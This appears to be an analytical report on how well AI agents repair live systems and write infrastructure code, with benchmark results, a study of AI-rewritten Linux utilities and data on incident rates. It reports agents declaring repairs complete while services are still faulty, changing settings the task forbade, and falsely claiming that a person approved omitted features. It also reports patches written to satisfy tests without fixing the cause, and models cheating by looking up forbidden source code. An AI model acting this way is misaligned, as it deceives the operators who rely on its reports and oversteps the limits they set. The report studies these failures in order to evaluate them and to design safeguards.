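Fu and colleagues tested ten pairings of a model with an agent program, each at several settings for how much the model reasons. The best single configuration, which used GPT-6 Astra, passed 64.3% of its trials. The table shows averages over all the settings. Its third column gives an estimate of how often an agent would pass the same task three times in a row.

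| Model | Passed | Three passes in a row | Average cost per trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.0% | 41.0% | $3.28 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.0% | 34.5% | $2.00 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 44.0% | 24.2% | $3.99 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 39.3% | 17.3% | $0.81 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.3% | 18.4% | $2.51 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 35.7% | 14.9% | $2.30 |
| GLM-5.3 | 30.7% | 9.6% | $1.97 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 28.0% | 9.1% | $1.14 |
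| Grok 4.7 | 26.3% | 9.5% | $6.27 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 25.6% | 9.0% | $1.49 |

The figures are imprecise because they come from only 20 tasks. The 95% interval for GPT-6 Astra runs from 43% to 74%, so its lead over Claude Opus 5.5 could be luck. Newer versions tend to do better, but by varying amounts. Opus 5.5's pass rate was 18 percentage points higher than Opus 5's, while GPT-6 Sol's was only two points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

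Results also varied sharply between tasks, which the averages don't show. On a task that combined three faults, in a database connection pool, a membership check and a cache, GPT-6 Astra failed all 15 trials, while Opus 5.5 passed 13. On a fault in the component that orders chat messages, GPT-6 Astra passed 14 of 15 and Opus 5.5 passed only four. An operator choosing between them would learn more from testing both on faults its own systems have had than from the overall ranking.

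### Not knowing when to stop

The agents made their first correct change after a median of 3.3 minutes, well within the ten minutes that Google's example of a 99.99% service allows for a repair. They made every change in the reference solution in 1,638 of the 2,967 trials with usable records, but only 59% of those 1,638 passed.

About half of the other 672 failed because the agent made the right changes but declared success before the service had recovered. Sometimes a queue was still emptying or a program was still restarting. More often, the fault had left damage that the agent did not clear, such as duplicated records or a backlog of work. AWS's October 2025 outage also continued after the DNS records were restored, so an agent that declared it over at that point would have made the same mistake.

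Nearly all the rest failed a safety check, often because the agent did something in addition to the correct changes. In 145 trials, it moved a maintenance job to a time that was still unsafe. In 38, it corrected the size of a connection pool and then raised it above the permitted maximum.

Agents were especially poor at noticing a second fault. Twelve of the tasks had more than one fault, and in 595 trials on these tasks the agent made only some of the necessary changes. It declared the repair complete in 549 of those trials, but only 15 of the 595 passed. Fu and colleagues observe that agents tend to finish once the alarm stops. This is poor evidence of a complete repair when one fault can hide another.

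The failures fall into these groups, and one trial can belong to several:

| What went wrong | Share of failed trials |
|---|---|
| The fault, or damage from it, remained | 42% |
| The repair did not survive a restart or the fault's next trigger | 40% |
| The agent declared success while the service was still unhealthy | 39% |
| The agent changed a setting that the task did not permit | 23% |
| The agent ran out of time or steps without declaring success | 16% |

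The fourth group matters most for the action ban, because a failed repair may leave an outage no worse, but a change to the wrong setting can start another. This group makes up about 15% of the 3,000 trials. In more than half of these cases, the agent changed a part of the system other than the faulty one. The agents couldn't see the checks, so not every such change was a knowing breach.

Among trials in which the agent made every correct change, those where it declared success within two minutes of the last one passed 71.7% of the time, compared with 18.6% where it took ten minutes or longer. This seems to contradict the idea that agents stop too early. Part of the explanation is that agents that carried on often made further changes, some of which did harm. Trials with no further changes passed 69.6% of the time, compared with 53.0% for trials with further changes.

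Fu and colleagues conclude that agents should test the service under load and otherwise leave a working fix alone. This is sensible advice, but the figures do not prove that lingering causes failure. The pattern holds even within individual tasks, so it cannot be explained by slow agents having harder tasks. But two attempts at the same task can still go differently, and an agent may have lingered because it could see that something was still wrong.

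An agent can mistake a brief improvement for a repair, as a small experiment by Fu and colleagues shows. They altered one task so that an outside program restored the fault about once a second, which made a lasting repair impossible. In 11 of 17 trials, the agent reported that it had solved the problem, each time after a single test that happened to succeed just before the fault returned. In 17 trials of the unaltered task, the agent always repaired the fault and reported this correctly. A hurried engineer could make the same mistake, but repeating the test for a minute would reveal the fault.

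Letting the models reason for longer helped little. Across the eight models with the same five reasoning settings, the pass rate rose from 39.2% at the lowest setting to 43.8% at the highest, a difference that could be due to chance. The average cost per trial rose from $1.46 to $3.38. Muse Spark 1.3 was an exception, improving from 23% to 42% over its six settings.

The approval rule would miss many of these mistakes. A person who approves each action sees only what the agent proposes, and would be right to approve the correct half of a partial repair. A better safeguard is a separate check on the service that the agent cannot mark as complete. AWS's release pipeline already includes a similar check for ordinary changes. A monitor that tracks user requests would catch most cases where the agent stops too early, because the service would still be visibly faulty. It would miss a repair that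 works only until the next restart, so the operator would also have to test a restart on a small part of the system.

### The right diagnosis and the wrong action

An agent that correctly diagnoses a fault may still not know how to repair it. *Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?* (Qi, Luan and colleagues, 2026) measured this gap using 302 incidents that the researchers created in a demonstration online shop. Each model received the logs, system events and performance figures from an incident and had to name the faulty service, the type of fault and a repair. The researchers then compared the repair with lists of valid and invalid ones.

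In one incident, a DNS fault stopped the shop's basket service from looking up the addresses of other programs. The valid action was to repair the lookup. Models often choose to restart a service in such cases, but a restart would have left the lookup broken.

The main models came from the Qwen, Kimi, MiniMax, DeepSeek and GLM families. In their strongest setup, which also let them retrieve related material, they identified the right service in 91.4% to 99.7% of incidents but proposed a valid repair in only 36.8% to 60.3%. Even when they identified both the service and the type of fault correctly, 39.5% to 62.0% of their repairs were invalid. Errors were most common for DNS, web-request and memory faults, where the repair depends on details of the configuration.

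Qi and colleagues also gave the correct diagnoses to a fixed rule that matches each type of fault with a standard repair. The rule chose a valid action 59.9% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the best model when its diagnosis was correct. On this test, the model helped find the fault, but the rule was about as good at choosing the repair. Engineers who can list the likely faults in advance therefore have little reason to let a language model choose the repair.

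The marking may be somewhat harsh, since an unlisted repair could still work. Qwen's repairs were marked valid for 146 of the 302 incidents, and these repairs restored the service when the researchers tried them on the running shop.

A bigger limitation is that the models had to choose a repair without testing it. In SREGym, where agents could observe the result and try again, a correct diagnosis led to a successful repair 68% to 89% of the time. The models and faults were different, so comparing the two figures does not measure the benefit of trying again, but a second attempt plausibly closes much of the gap. Agents in SREGym even repaired 22% to 62% of the faults they had diagnosed wrongly, either because a standard remedy happened to work or because they noticed that the problem persisted and revised the diagnosis.

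### Undoing a failed repair

A failed repair might itself harm a live service, so Stratus, a research system, undoes each failed repair before trying another. Its results on SREGym are not an independent assessment, because Clark, Su and two of their SREGym colleagues also helped build Stratus.

Stratus with Claude Sonnet 4.6 repaired 78.5% of all faults in the runs without distractions, the highest rate in the benchmark. Clark and colleagues attribute this to undoing and retrying. Stratus averaged 1.88 repair attempts when its first diagnosis was right and 3.82 when the diagnosis was wrong. But the evidence for their explanation is weak. Claude Code, using the same model, repaired 75.6%, and when the benchmark added distractions it repaired 76.3% while Stratus fell to 61.1%. The two agents also differ in other ways, such as how they read the logs, so running Stratus with the undo step switched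 off would be a fairer test.

Undoing failed repairs may still be worthwhile for safety, even if it does not raise the success rate. It keeps an agent from adding one wrong change to another, which makes the engineer's job easier if the agent gives up. An undo step inside the agent can easily restore a setting, but it cannot bring back a deleted disk like the one at PocketOS.

### The comparison with human administrators

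The largest reported lead of people over AI agents is in database repair. *DBA-Bench* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight automated systems on 106 faults in live, busy databases running PostgreSQL, a widely used database system. Six of the automated systems used general-purpose models, and two were specialised database agents running GPT-5.5. A repair had to remove the fault or restore performance without breaking safety rules. Human database administrators safely repaired 93.4% of the faults, compared with 17.9% for the best automated system.

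Across 848 automated runs, the systems diagnosed 32.7% of the faults and fixed 19.6%, including 12.4% that they fixed safely. Most failures therefore began with diagnosis, which had been easy for models in the demonstration shop. The shop had only eight types of fault, while a database agent had to find the cause among thousands of performance measurements and a lot of unrelated activity. Production systems are more like the database. Safe repairs also fell from 19.6% of the easy faults to 7.6% of the hard ones.

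The gap of 75 percentage points is far too large to be due to chance, even though each system had only one attempt at each fault. It has probably narrowed since Chen and colleagues published the results in July 2026, because the specialised agents used GPT-5.5 and stronger models are now available.

A newer database benchmark suggests progress, but no human took the test, so it doesn't show how close agents are to people. *DiagDBench* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight agents on 454 faults in PostgreSQL and MySQL, another common database. The researchers favoured faults that an earlier agent had found difficult. The best agent, which used GPT-6 Astra, scored 56.24 out of 100, while all the agents using other models scored below 45. These scores are points rather than success rates, with 70% for the repair and the rest for the written report. A repair earns 80 of its 100 points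 if it returns the database to its normal speed, more if the database ends up faster, and none if it leaves the database at least eight times slower.

In more than half of the unsatisfactory repairs by the GPT-6 Astra agent, the database worked again but remained over 20% slower than normal. The agents usually dealt with the main cause but did not check overall performance well enough, a weakness also seen in Incident-Arena. *DiagDBench* also shows how much agents gain from testing their repairs. Two older systems wrote only a diagnostic report, which a separate model then turned into commands. They scored about 20, although they also used GPT-6 Astra.

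People do not always do as well as the administrators in DBA-Bench. InfoQ (2025) describes a comparison by Tomasz Szandała in which human reliability engineers found the root cause of 62% of faults in a test shop, while GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Mistral-small found 44% to 58%. Those models are long out of date, and the comparison covered only eight failure scenarios and no repairs. Still, it is a reason not to treat 93.4% as the normal human success rate, since experts on one kind of database may do much better than engineers facing an unfamiliar system.

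Success rates also leave out time. Suppose, with invented figures, that engineers take 45 minutes on average to end an outage, and that an agent can try first, taking five minutes and succeeding 60% of the time. If a failed attempt only delays the engineers by those five minutes, the average outage shrinks to 23 minutes. The agent lengthens the average outage if its failed attempts each add more than 55 minutes, on average, to the engineers' work. So an agent far less capable than an administrator could still shorten outages if its failures are harmless and somebody notices them. The partial repairs in Incident-Arena are harder to notice because the agent nearly always declared them complete.

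### What operators report from production

Companies that use such agents report better results, mostly for diagnosis. Kuaishou, a Chinese video company, runs more than 200,000 small services for over 400 million daily users. *KRCA* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a diagnostic system that the company developed with Nankai University and has used for more than six months. The system starts with the failing request and follows the chain of services behind it, discarding those whose errors and delays do not match. It then arranges the remaining services' abnormal measurements into a map of possible causes. Several language-model agents check the map and write a report, and engineers carry out the repair.

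Across 483 production incidents, KRCA identified the correct cause 82% of the time, and the average time to find the cause fell from about 52 minutes to 11.8. Google found a much smaller reduction, 10%, in controlled tests of AI-generated hypotheses, but it timed the whole process of limiting an incident's effects, of which finding the cause is only one part. Finding the cause 40 minutes sooner does not shorten an outage by 40 minutes if engineers could have restored the service without knowing the cause, for instance by rolling back a recent release.

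KRCA only gives advice, which is compatible with the exclusion thesis. Its design responds to a weakness that the benchmarks exposed. Jiang and colleagues found that a language model's accuracy at working out causes from a set of abnormal measurements fell from 100% to around 30% as the set grew. With constraints written by experts, accuracy stayed above 60%. In KRCA, conventional software therefore does most of the narrowing down before the model begins.

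Less evidence is available for other systems. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (Balasubramanian, 2026) reviews research on keeping cloud systems running and covers XiHe, another incident agent, whose operator reports more than 3,000 incidents over 12 months. As with Google's AI Operator, this count does not show that outages end sooner. Balasubramanian cautions that every production report on such agents comes from the operator that built the agent. Those operators benefit from good results, but they also have the records that outsiders need: how many repairs the agent attempted, how many someone had to undo, and how long similar outages lasted without it.

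## AI-written and human-written Linux utilities compared

An agent that is unreliable at repairing live systems might still write good code for them, because the code can be checked many times before anyone uses it. The strongest evidence that agents can write good code is *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (Shafique, Miller and Heymann, 2026), from the University of Wisconsin–Madison. The researchers had AI agents rewrite ten standard Linux utilities, then tried to make both the new and the existing versions fail. They found 19 failures in the human-written programs and five in the AI-written ones. This result challenges the code ban, but not the action ban or the approval rule.

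Utilities are programs that people and scripts run from the command line. Some of the ten are part of foundational infrastructure. Dash, for example, is a shell, which runs the commands in scripts, and make builds other software, including the core of Linux, from source code.

### Rewriting programs from their manuals

The agents ran in Claude Code, mainly on the model Claude Opus 4.8. They worked from each utility's manual and had orders not to read the original source code or run the original program. The work had five stages:

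1. An agent turned the manual into a checklist of features and a set of tests, and added any public tests that already existed for the utility.
2. An agent designed the program and listed the points on which the manual was unclear, which a person then settled.
3. An agent wrote the program in C, one checklist item at a time, testing and correcting it along the way.
4. A fresh agent compared the program with the manual and sent it back if anything was missing or wrong.
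5. Another fresh agent looked for security flaws with standard debugging tools and sent those back too.

The last two stages repeated until the agents had no serious findings left or had done 20 security audits. The small utilities took little time, but `less` and `make` took hundreds of revisions. The study therefore measures what AI can do with an experienced programmer in charge, not what someone gets by asking a chatbot for a program.

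### Two kinds of fuzz testing

Fuzz testing means feeding a program random input to see whether it crashes (stops abnormally) or hangs (keeps running without finishing). Barton Miller, one of the three researchers, had the idea during a thunderstorm in 1988. According to Linux Magazine's *Fuzzing and the quest for safer software*, lightning garbled the characters he was sending to the university's computer over a phone line, and many programs could not handle them.

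Classic fuzzing tests a program with random inputs, without using knowledge of how it works inside. Shafique and colleagues generated 4,280 random inputs, some as large as 100 megabytes, and combined them with randomly chosen command-line options. They ran dash, a shell, in an isolated container because random text could form a real command, such as one that reboots the machine.

The study used a coverage-guided fuzzing tool called AFL++, which starts from valid example inputs and changes them at random. It keeps the changed inputs that reach new parts of the program's code and changes those further, so it can get past the early checks that reject purely random input. Both versions of each utility got the same starting examples and settings. To keep the test independent, the agents were not allowed to fuzz their own programs during development, though the maintainers of the human-written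 programs have had fuzzing tools available for decades.

AFL++ found 17 of the failures and classic fuzzing found 11. Four of the hangs turned up under both methods, but none of the crashes did, partly because AFL++ could not test `less`, which needs a terminal. Other methods would probably have found more bugs, so a score of zero doesn't mean a program has none.

### Nineteen failures against five

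| Utility | Lines of code, human / AI | Failures, human-written | Failures, AI-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat (prints files) | 1,583 / 439 | None | None |
| dash (runs commands) | 10,416 / 12,662 | 2 crashes | None |
| dc (calculator) | 2,809 / 2,572 | 1 hang | 1 hang |
| grep (searches text) | 8,089 / 4,428 | 1 hang | 1 hang |
| less (displays text by the page) | 17,517 / 19,582 | 3 crashes | None |
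| make (builds software) | 15,158 / 14,378 | 1 crash | None |
| ptx (indexes words) | 3,123 / 1,582 | 1 crash, 1 hang | 1 crash, 1 hang |
| strings (finds text in binary files) | 991 / 889 | None | None |
| tac (prints lines in reverse) | 2,140 / 412 | 1 crash, 1 hang | None |
| tnftp (transfers files) | 9,752 / 9,026 | 7 crashes | 1 crash |
| Total | 71,578 / 65,970 | 15 crashes, 4 hangs | 2 crashes, 3 hangs |

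The crash in make is an example of the kind of mistake the AI version avoided. A file of instructions for make can define names that stand for longer text, and make replaces each name with its definition. The definition `f = $(call f)` refers to itself, so each replacement requires another. The human-written make recognises the simplest self-references but not this one, so it keeps replacing until it runs out of memory for nested steps and crashes. The AI-written make limits how deeply replacements can nest and reports an error when it reaches that limit.

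A bug found in both versions counts as two of the 24 failures. Four of the AI versions' five failures also occur in the human-written versions. Three of those come from libraries, which are existing code that both versions use, and the fourth occurs when dc tries to calculate an enormous power. That leaves one failure found only in an AI version and 15 found only in human-written ones.

Four of those 15 failures are absent from the AI versions because those versions do less. The AI-written dash rejects an unusual construction that crashes the original. The AI-written tac refuses the malformed search patterns that cause both of the original's failures, and the AI-written tnftp avoids a crash by silently discarding accented letters and other non-English characters typed at its prompt. Without these four, the count is still 11 to one, so narrower features explain only a small part of the gap.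 Program size does not explain it either, since the AI versions are only 8% shorter in total.

Ten programs are still a small sample. The AI version had fewer failures for five utilities and the same number for the other five. If neither kind of programmer were better, all five differences would favor the same kind one time in 16. Tnftp alone accounts for seven of the 19 human failures. Without it, the human versions had 12 failures and the AI versions had four.

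The choice of utilities may also have favoured AI. Miller, Zhang and Heymann (2020), in *The Relevance of Classic Fuzz Testing*, had already fuzzed many such programs, and Shafique and colleagues chose their ten partly because of this long history of testing. If they leaned towards utilities whose human-written versions were known to fail, they would have found more failures in those versions than in a random selection. At least one of the tnftp crashes was a bug they had reported in 2022.

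### Hangs were not more common in the AI versions

The AI-written utilities had three hangs and the human-written ones had four. Shafique and colleagues write that the AI-generated code was "more likely to have hangs such as infinite loops", but this is true only of hangs as a share of failures, which was 60% for the AI versions and 21% for the human versions. The AI versions' share was higher only because they had so few crashes.

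The three hangs, in the AI versions of dc, grep and ptx, would all have ended given enough time and memory. The only infinite loop in the results was in the human-written ptx, although an audit had found and fixed one in the AI-written dash during development.

The AI-written ptx was slow because it repeatedly rescanned the text around each word, even though the agents were told to avoid needlessly inefficient methods. It took about ten minutes to process an ordinary 100-megabyte file, compared with 15 seconds for the original. A file of only 2.6 megabytes with no line breaks took more than ten minutes. A user could easily have such a file, whereas few people would define a name in make as a call to itself, so counting bugs does not show how often a program will fail in normal use.

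### A make that could build almost nothing

The AI-written make passed all its agent-written tests and went through more than 20 audits against the manual, but it could still build little more than a simple program. The researchers found this by trying it on real software, including three configurations of the Linux kernel and 17 other packages, such as the database PostgreSQL. Finding and adding what was missing took about another week.

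In less, eleven options did nothing. The program recognised each option and stored its setting, but never used it. This went unnoticed through four audits, and 1,217 of the 1,221 tests passed. Some tests checked only that a program accepted an option. Such a test for line numbering would pass if less started without an error, even if no line numbers appeared.

The agents also reported their own progress unreliably. They declared placeholder features finished and skipped others, claiming that someone had agreed to leave them out when nobody had. Shafique and colleagues conclude that an agent's claims are hypotheses to verify, and Jarmak gives the same advice about agents' incident reports.

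The auditing agents also made mistakes. One decided that grep should reject a negative limit on the number of matching lines, although the manual defines a negative limit as no limit. An agent changed the program accordingly, and the next audit reversed the change. Four audits and the original project's tests all failed to reveal that another grep option was missing. Repeated audits removed many faults, but a verdict of "accept" was poor evidence that a large program was complete.

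### Why an agent's tests share its blind spots

A test helps only if it checks for the right result, and an agent bases its tests on the same reading of the manual as its code. If the agent writing grep had made the auditor's mistake about negative limits, it would have written code that rejects them and a test that checks that they are rejected, and the test would have passed. If an agent overlooks a feature, it writes neither the code nor a test for it.

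Letting a model see its own code first makes this worse. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, collected faulty programs that five models had written for short tasks, then asked the same models for tests. Tests written from the task description alone caught 25% of the faults, while tests written after the faulty code in the same conversation caught about 14%. Both sets of tests ran more than 95% of the lines of code on average, so the usual measure of thoroughness didn't show the difference.

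Those rates are low partly because Konstantinou and colleagues deliberately kept faults that were hard to detect and used mostly small models, so the direction of the effect is more useful than its size. The Wisconsin agents wrote tests from the manual before any code, which is the better order, but their tests still missed most of what was wrong with make. Writing the tests first stops a model from copying errors from its code into its tests, but it cannot correct a misreading of the manual.

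When an agent revises its tests along with its code, the two can agree while both are wrong. *TDD-Agent* (2026) describes an experiment with an agent that works this way, in which most of the failed programs passed the agent's own tests but not the project's hidden ones. Testing one feature at a time can also miss errors, because real software uses many features together. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures this gap by giving agents tests of single features, then running hidden tests that combine them. Building the Linux kernel similarly tested many of make's features together.

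Weak tests are fairly easy to find automatically. In *ProgramBench*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2026) ran AI-written tests against a dummy program that was obviously wrong. The program passed 18.5% of the tests on average, which fell to 3.7% when the agent had to revise tests that an automatic checker flagged as weak. The same method would probably have exposed the `less` tests that checked only whether an option was accepted.

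It would not expose a misreading. That takes evidence from outside the agent, such as another project's tests or a real workload. The researchers had plenty of both because people have used these utilities for decades. They could also settle a doubtful case by running the original. A team writing a new control plane has no original to compare against, so it would have to rely more on human reviewers, formal verification and a staged rollout.

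### What the fuzz tests leave out

A version of grep that silently skipped every tenth match would pass a fuzz test, and an option that does nothing has little code that could crash. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes more generally that logic bugs, in which a program breaks the rules it is supposed to follow, rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. They can also do great damage, as in October 2025, when programs that had neither crashed nor hung emptied DynamoDB's DNS record.

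Tests of whether AI-written programs behave correctly have given less favourable results, at least for agents working alone. Yang and colleagues asked agents to rebuild 200 programs without the source code, internet access or human help, then compared the rebuilt programs' output with that of the originals. In May 2026 the best of nine models, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests for only 3% of the programs, and no model passed every test for any program. Newer models are stronger, and the Wisconsin team had people directing the work and did not require identical output. The findings are still a reason to check the ten utilities for correct results as well as crashes.

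The AI versions also went through a series of security audits just before the fuzzing, and the human-written versions did not. The audits of `less` found reads outside the proper area of memory and more than 200 uses of memory that the program had never set, all in code that agents had recently written. AI review and fuzzing find many of the same bugs. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) compared Google's AI bug finder with a fuzzer on the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code, and puts the overlap at 25% to about 60%, depending on how it is measured. The audits therefore probably removed many failures that the fuzzing would otherwise have found in the AI versions.

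A project that bans AI-written code can still use AI to look for bugs and have people fix them, and it might get much of the benefit that way. Someone could test this by running the same audits on the human-written utilities, having the maintainers fix the bugs these uncover, and repeating the fuzzing.

### From small utilities to cloud systems

Opus 4.8 may have seen the original programs, or discussions of their bugs, during training. Shafique and colleagues acknowledge this but saw no noticeable similarity between the two sets of code. Plain copying is also unlikely to explain the result, since it would have reproduced the bugs. But old bug reports could have helped the agents avoid known mistakes, and a new system would have no such reports.

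Yang and colleagues tested for memorisation by making models use a different programming language from the original program's. Scores fell for Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6, rose slightly for three GPT models and barely changed for the rest. The Wisconsin programs were in C, like the originals, so a Claude model may have benefited from memorisation there, but the drop in Claude's scores could equally mean that the new languages suited the tasks less well. When Yang and colleagues allowed internet access but forbade looking up the source code, their automated judges flagged three of the four models they tested for cheating on 20% to 36% of tasks. Forbidding an agent to read the original code therefore doesn't guarantee that it won't.

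Most work on foundational infrastructure changes existing code, which may be harder for AI than writing new code. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, who work for the security company 1Password, asked Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT 5.5 to patch six serious flaws in real software. Both models had a low success rate. They often fixed only some of the vulnerable code, or added a check that satisfied the tests without removing the cause. Pogorelec (2026), in *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem*, likewise reports that AI patches can stop a crash without fixing the bug. Mierczuk and colleagues chose complex flaws, so ordinary maintenance may go better.

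The Wisconsin team tried one such change by asking an agent to replace the library behind the crash in ptx with a safer one. The replacement took about 15 minutes. The agent noticed that the new library did not support the syntax that two of ptx's options required, and asked a person what to do. This is encouraging, but ptx has fewer than 1,600 lines, all recently written by the same kind of agent.

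The utilities also run on a single machine, and most are single programs that do one job. The AWS and Exchange Online outages each happened because several things coincided. Fuzzing one program at a time cannot recreate that, whether a human or an AI wrote the code.

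## Incident rates for AI-written code

Fuzzing a finished utility can show that it crashes, but an operator deciding whether to accept AI-written code needs to know how often such code causes trouble in production. Limiting the change failure rate to AI-written changes gives an incident rate:

incident rate = production incidents caused by AI-written changes / AI-written changes released

To calculate and interpret an incident rate for AI-written code, a researcher needs a count of incidents, a count of code changes, a rule for deciding which changes AI wrote, and a comparable set of changes written by people. Surveys usually lack the count of changes. Repository studies usually have it, but they count events such as bug fixes, which are easier to observe than incidents.

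Even the count of changes needs care, because teams don't release all the code they write. CircleCI's *The new reality of software delivery* (2026), which analyses 28 million automated build and test runs, describes teams that write far more code than before but get fewer changes into production. Dividing such a team's incidents by the lines it writes would make AI look much safer than dividing them by the changes it releases.

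### The survey of 300 engineering leaders

In July and August 2026, Undo surveyed 300 senior engineering leaders at large US and UK companies that develop mission-critical software. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that 81% of them said their organisation had suffered a production incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months. Undo sells debugging tools, so it benefits if people believe AI-written code needs a lot of debugging.

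The 81% is a share of companies, which says little about the share of changes that fail. Suppose every company releases the same number of AI-written changes, and each change has the same independent chance of causing an incident. If that chance is p and a company releases n changes, the probability of at least one incident is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Very different failure rates then produce the same 81%:

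| AI-written changes per company in six months | Failure rate that gives 81% |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 600 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 6,000 |

Stokel-Walker gives no comparable figure for incidents linked to human-written code, which would probably also be high at companies of this size. The phrase "linked to" is also broad and could cover cases like Amazon's, where the role of AI is disputed. The survey does show that many of these companies have had AI-linked incidents. The leaders also estimated that 35% of AI-generated code reaches production before their engineers fully understand it.

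### Where "1.7 times" and "43%" come from

The SREGym paper (Clark et al.) cites reports in its introduction that AI-generated code introduces 1.7 times more defects than human-written code, and that 43% of AI-generated code changes escape testing and cause production issues. Neither report measured how often changes caused production incidents.

CodeRabbit's *State of AI vs Human Code Generation Report* found about 1.7 times as many issues in pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) co-written by AI as in those written by people alone. CodeRabbit, which sells an AI code-review tool, examined 470 open-source pull requests, 320 co-written by AI and 150 written by people alone. The AI group averaged 10.83 issues per pull request, compared with 6.45 for the human group, according to ITPro's *AI is creating more software flaws*.

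These issues include complaints about readability, formatting and naming, and Help Net Security's *AI code looks fine until the review starts* reports that the largest relative gaps were in such categories. Logic and correctness problems were also about 75% more common in the AI group, so leaving out the formatting complaints would not remove the gap. But a problem in a proposed change is not an incident, since reviewers and tests exist to catch it. CodeRabbit counted issues per pull request rather than per line, so larger AI pull requests could explain part of the difference. It also acknowledges that it had difficulty checking whether a person or AI wrote the code.

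A survey found that 43% of AI-generated code requires manual debugging in production, according to IT Brief UK's *AI code needs production debugging, Lightrun report finds* (2026). The respondents were 200 leaders in reliability engineering and related work. Lightrun, which sells tools for debugging software while it runs, commissioned the survey from the research firm Global Surveyz, SecurityBrief UK reports. The figure is based on the leaders' answers rather than on tracking a set of code changes.

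A change can also need debugging without causing a production issue, such as when an engineer debugs an odd log message that no user would notice. If the SREGym paper's version of the claim were literally true, a company that releases 7,000 AI-written changes a month would have about 3,000 production issues a month, or 100 a day.

### What DORA found about stability

DORA (originally DevOps Research and Assessment) is a Google research programme that surveys technology workers. It calculates the change failure rate per deployment (one release of software to production), not per individual change. RedMonk (2025) explains that this measure did not fit well with DORA's others, so in 2024 DORA added a rework rate, the share of deployments that are unplanned and respond to a production problem.

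TechTarget reports that in DORA's 2024 survey of 3,000 people, each 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with a 7.2% decrease in delivery stability and a 1.5% decrease in throughput. The stability figure is a change in a score, so it does not mean that incidents rose by 7.2%.

The *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report* (DeBellis, Storer and colleagues, 2025) draws on a survey of nearly 5,000 people. It found that AI use was now associated with higher throughput, though often still with lower stability. The 2025 edition expresses effects in standard deviations, so comparing it with the 2024 edition does not show whether the loss of stability grew or shrank. DeBellis and colleagues describe AI as an amplifier that helps well-run organisations and worsens the problems of struggling ones.

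Both editions report correlations between people's answers. Organisations that adopt AI quickly may also take more risks in general, which would produce the same pattern. But Google sells AI models, so it has no commercial reason to want a finding that AI use is associated with instability.

In May 2026, DORA published a report on the financial return from AI. DevOps Paradox's *DOP 365* (2026) says the report describes a dip in productivity during the first one to three months, before output climbs. *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (7ynk3r, 2026) says the change failure rate in DORA's model rises from 5% to 6% after a company adopts AI. This figure comes from a financial model, so it is weaker evidence than a measured rate.

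Such a rise could also occur if AI-written changes were no worse than others, because one deployment can contain many changes. If each change has a 1% chance of making its deployment fail, a deployment of five changes fails 4.9% of the time (1 − 0.99⁵) and a deployment of six fails 5.9%. A team that uses AI to write more changes but deploys no more often will see its change failure rate rise even if each change is as safe as before.

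### Telemetry from companies adopting AI

Telemetry is data that development tools record automatically, so it does not depend on anyone's memory. The most alarming figures come from Faros AI's *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025*, which includes 2026 data on 22,000 developers. Faros AI, which sells software for analysing such data, reports 54% more bugs per developer and 242.7% more incidents per pull request, and concludes that the probability of an incident for each merged change has more than tripled.

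Another figure makes this hard to accept. 7ynk3r attributes a 242% rise in incidents per pull request to DORA's May report, alongside a rise of nearly 60% in monthly incidents. The 242% figure is almost certainly the same measurement. If incidents per pull request rose to 3.4 times their earlier level while total incidents rose to only 1.6 times theirs, the number of pull requests must have fallen by more than half, but Faros AI reports that output rose.

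The two figures may cover different companies, or Faros AI may have averaged percentage changes across teams. A small team that goes from one incident to ten counts as a 900% increase in such an average, even if the nine extra incidents hardly change the total. ITPro cites a much smaller increase from the software company Cortex, which found about 23% more incidents per pull request and 20% more pull requests per author.

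Neither figure separates AI-written changes from human-written ones. Both describe companies during a period of AI adoption, when other things changed too. Faros AI, for example, found that pull requests became 51.3% larger, and a larger change has more places for errors, whoever writes it.

### What happens to changes after merging

Repository studies that follow individual changes provide better evidence. *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (Tran, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) analyses 3.52 million changes made between April 2025 and April 2026 at a large technology company, evidently Google, where the researchers work. The company's tools record whether code comes from a person or an AI as it is written, so nobody has to guess afterwards. By March 2026, AI was producing about 69% of the code whose origin the tools had recorded.

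For C++, a language common in software that must run fast, engineers reverted (undid) AI-written changes about 0.9 times as often as human-written ones. Before they were merged, AI-written changes failed to build about 1.3 times as often as human-written ones, and reviewers raised 1.92 times as many objections that the author had to resolve. Tran and colleagues infer that automated checks and reviewers catch the fatal errors. The favourable revert rate therefore applies to AI-written code that has passed Google's checks, and a company with weaker checks should not expect the same rate.

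A revert rate also measures incidents only indirectly. Engineers sometimes revert a change before any user notices a problem, and sometimes fix a live fault with another change. Large changes are harder to revert once other work depends on them. The median AI-written change at Google altered 89 lines, compared with 33 for the median human-written one, so the revert count may miss more of AI's failures. Revert rates don't measure resource use either. Over the year, processor use grew about 5% more in functions written mainly by AI than in those written mainly by people, and memory use about 8% more, which leaves less spare capacity when traffic surges.

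*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company whose technology chief had set a goal of doubling output with AI. Between January 2024 and April 2026, the share of pull requests the company labelled AI-written rose from almost nothing to about 90%. Over the same period, the share of pull requests that reverted earlier work fell slightly.

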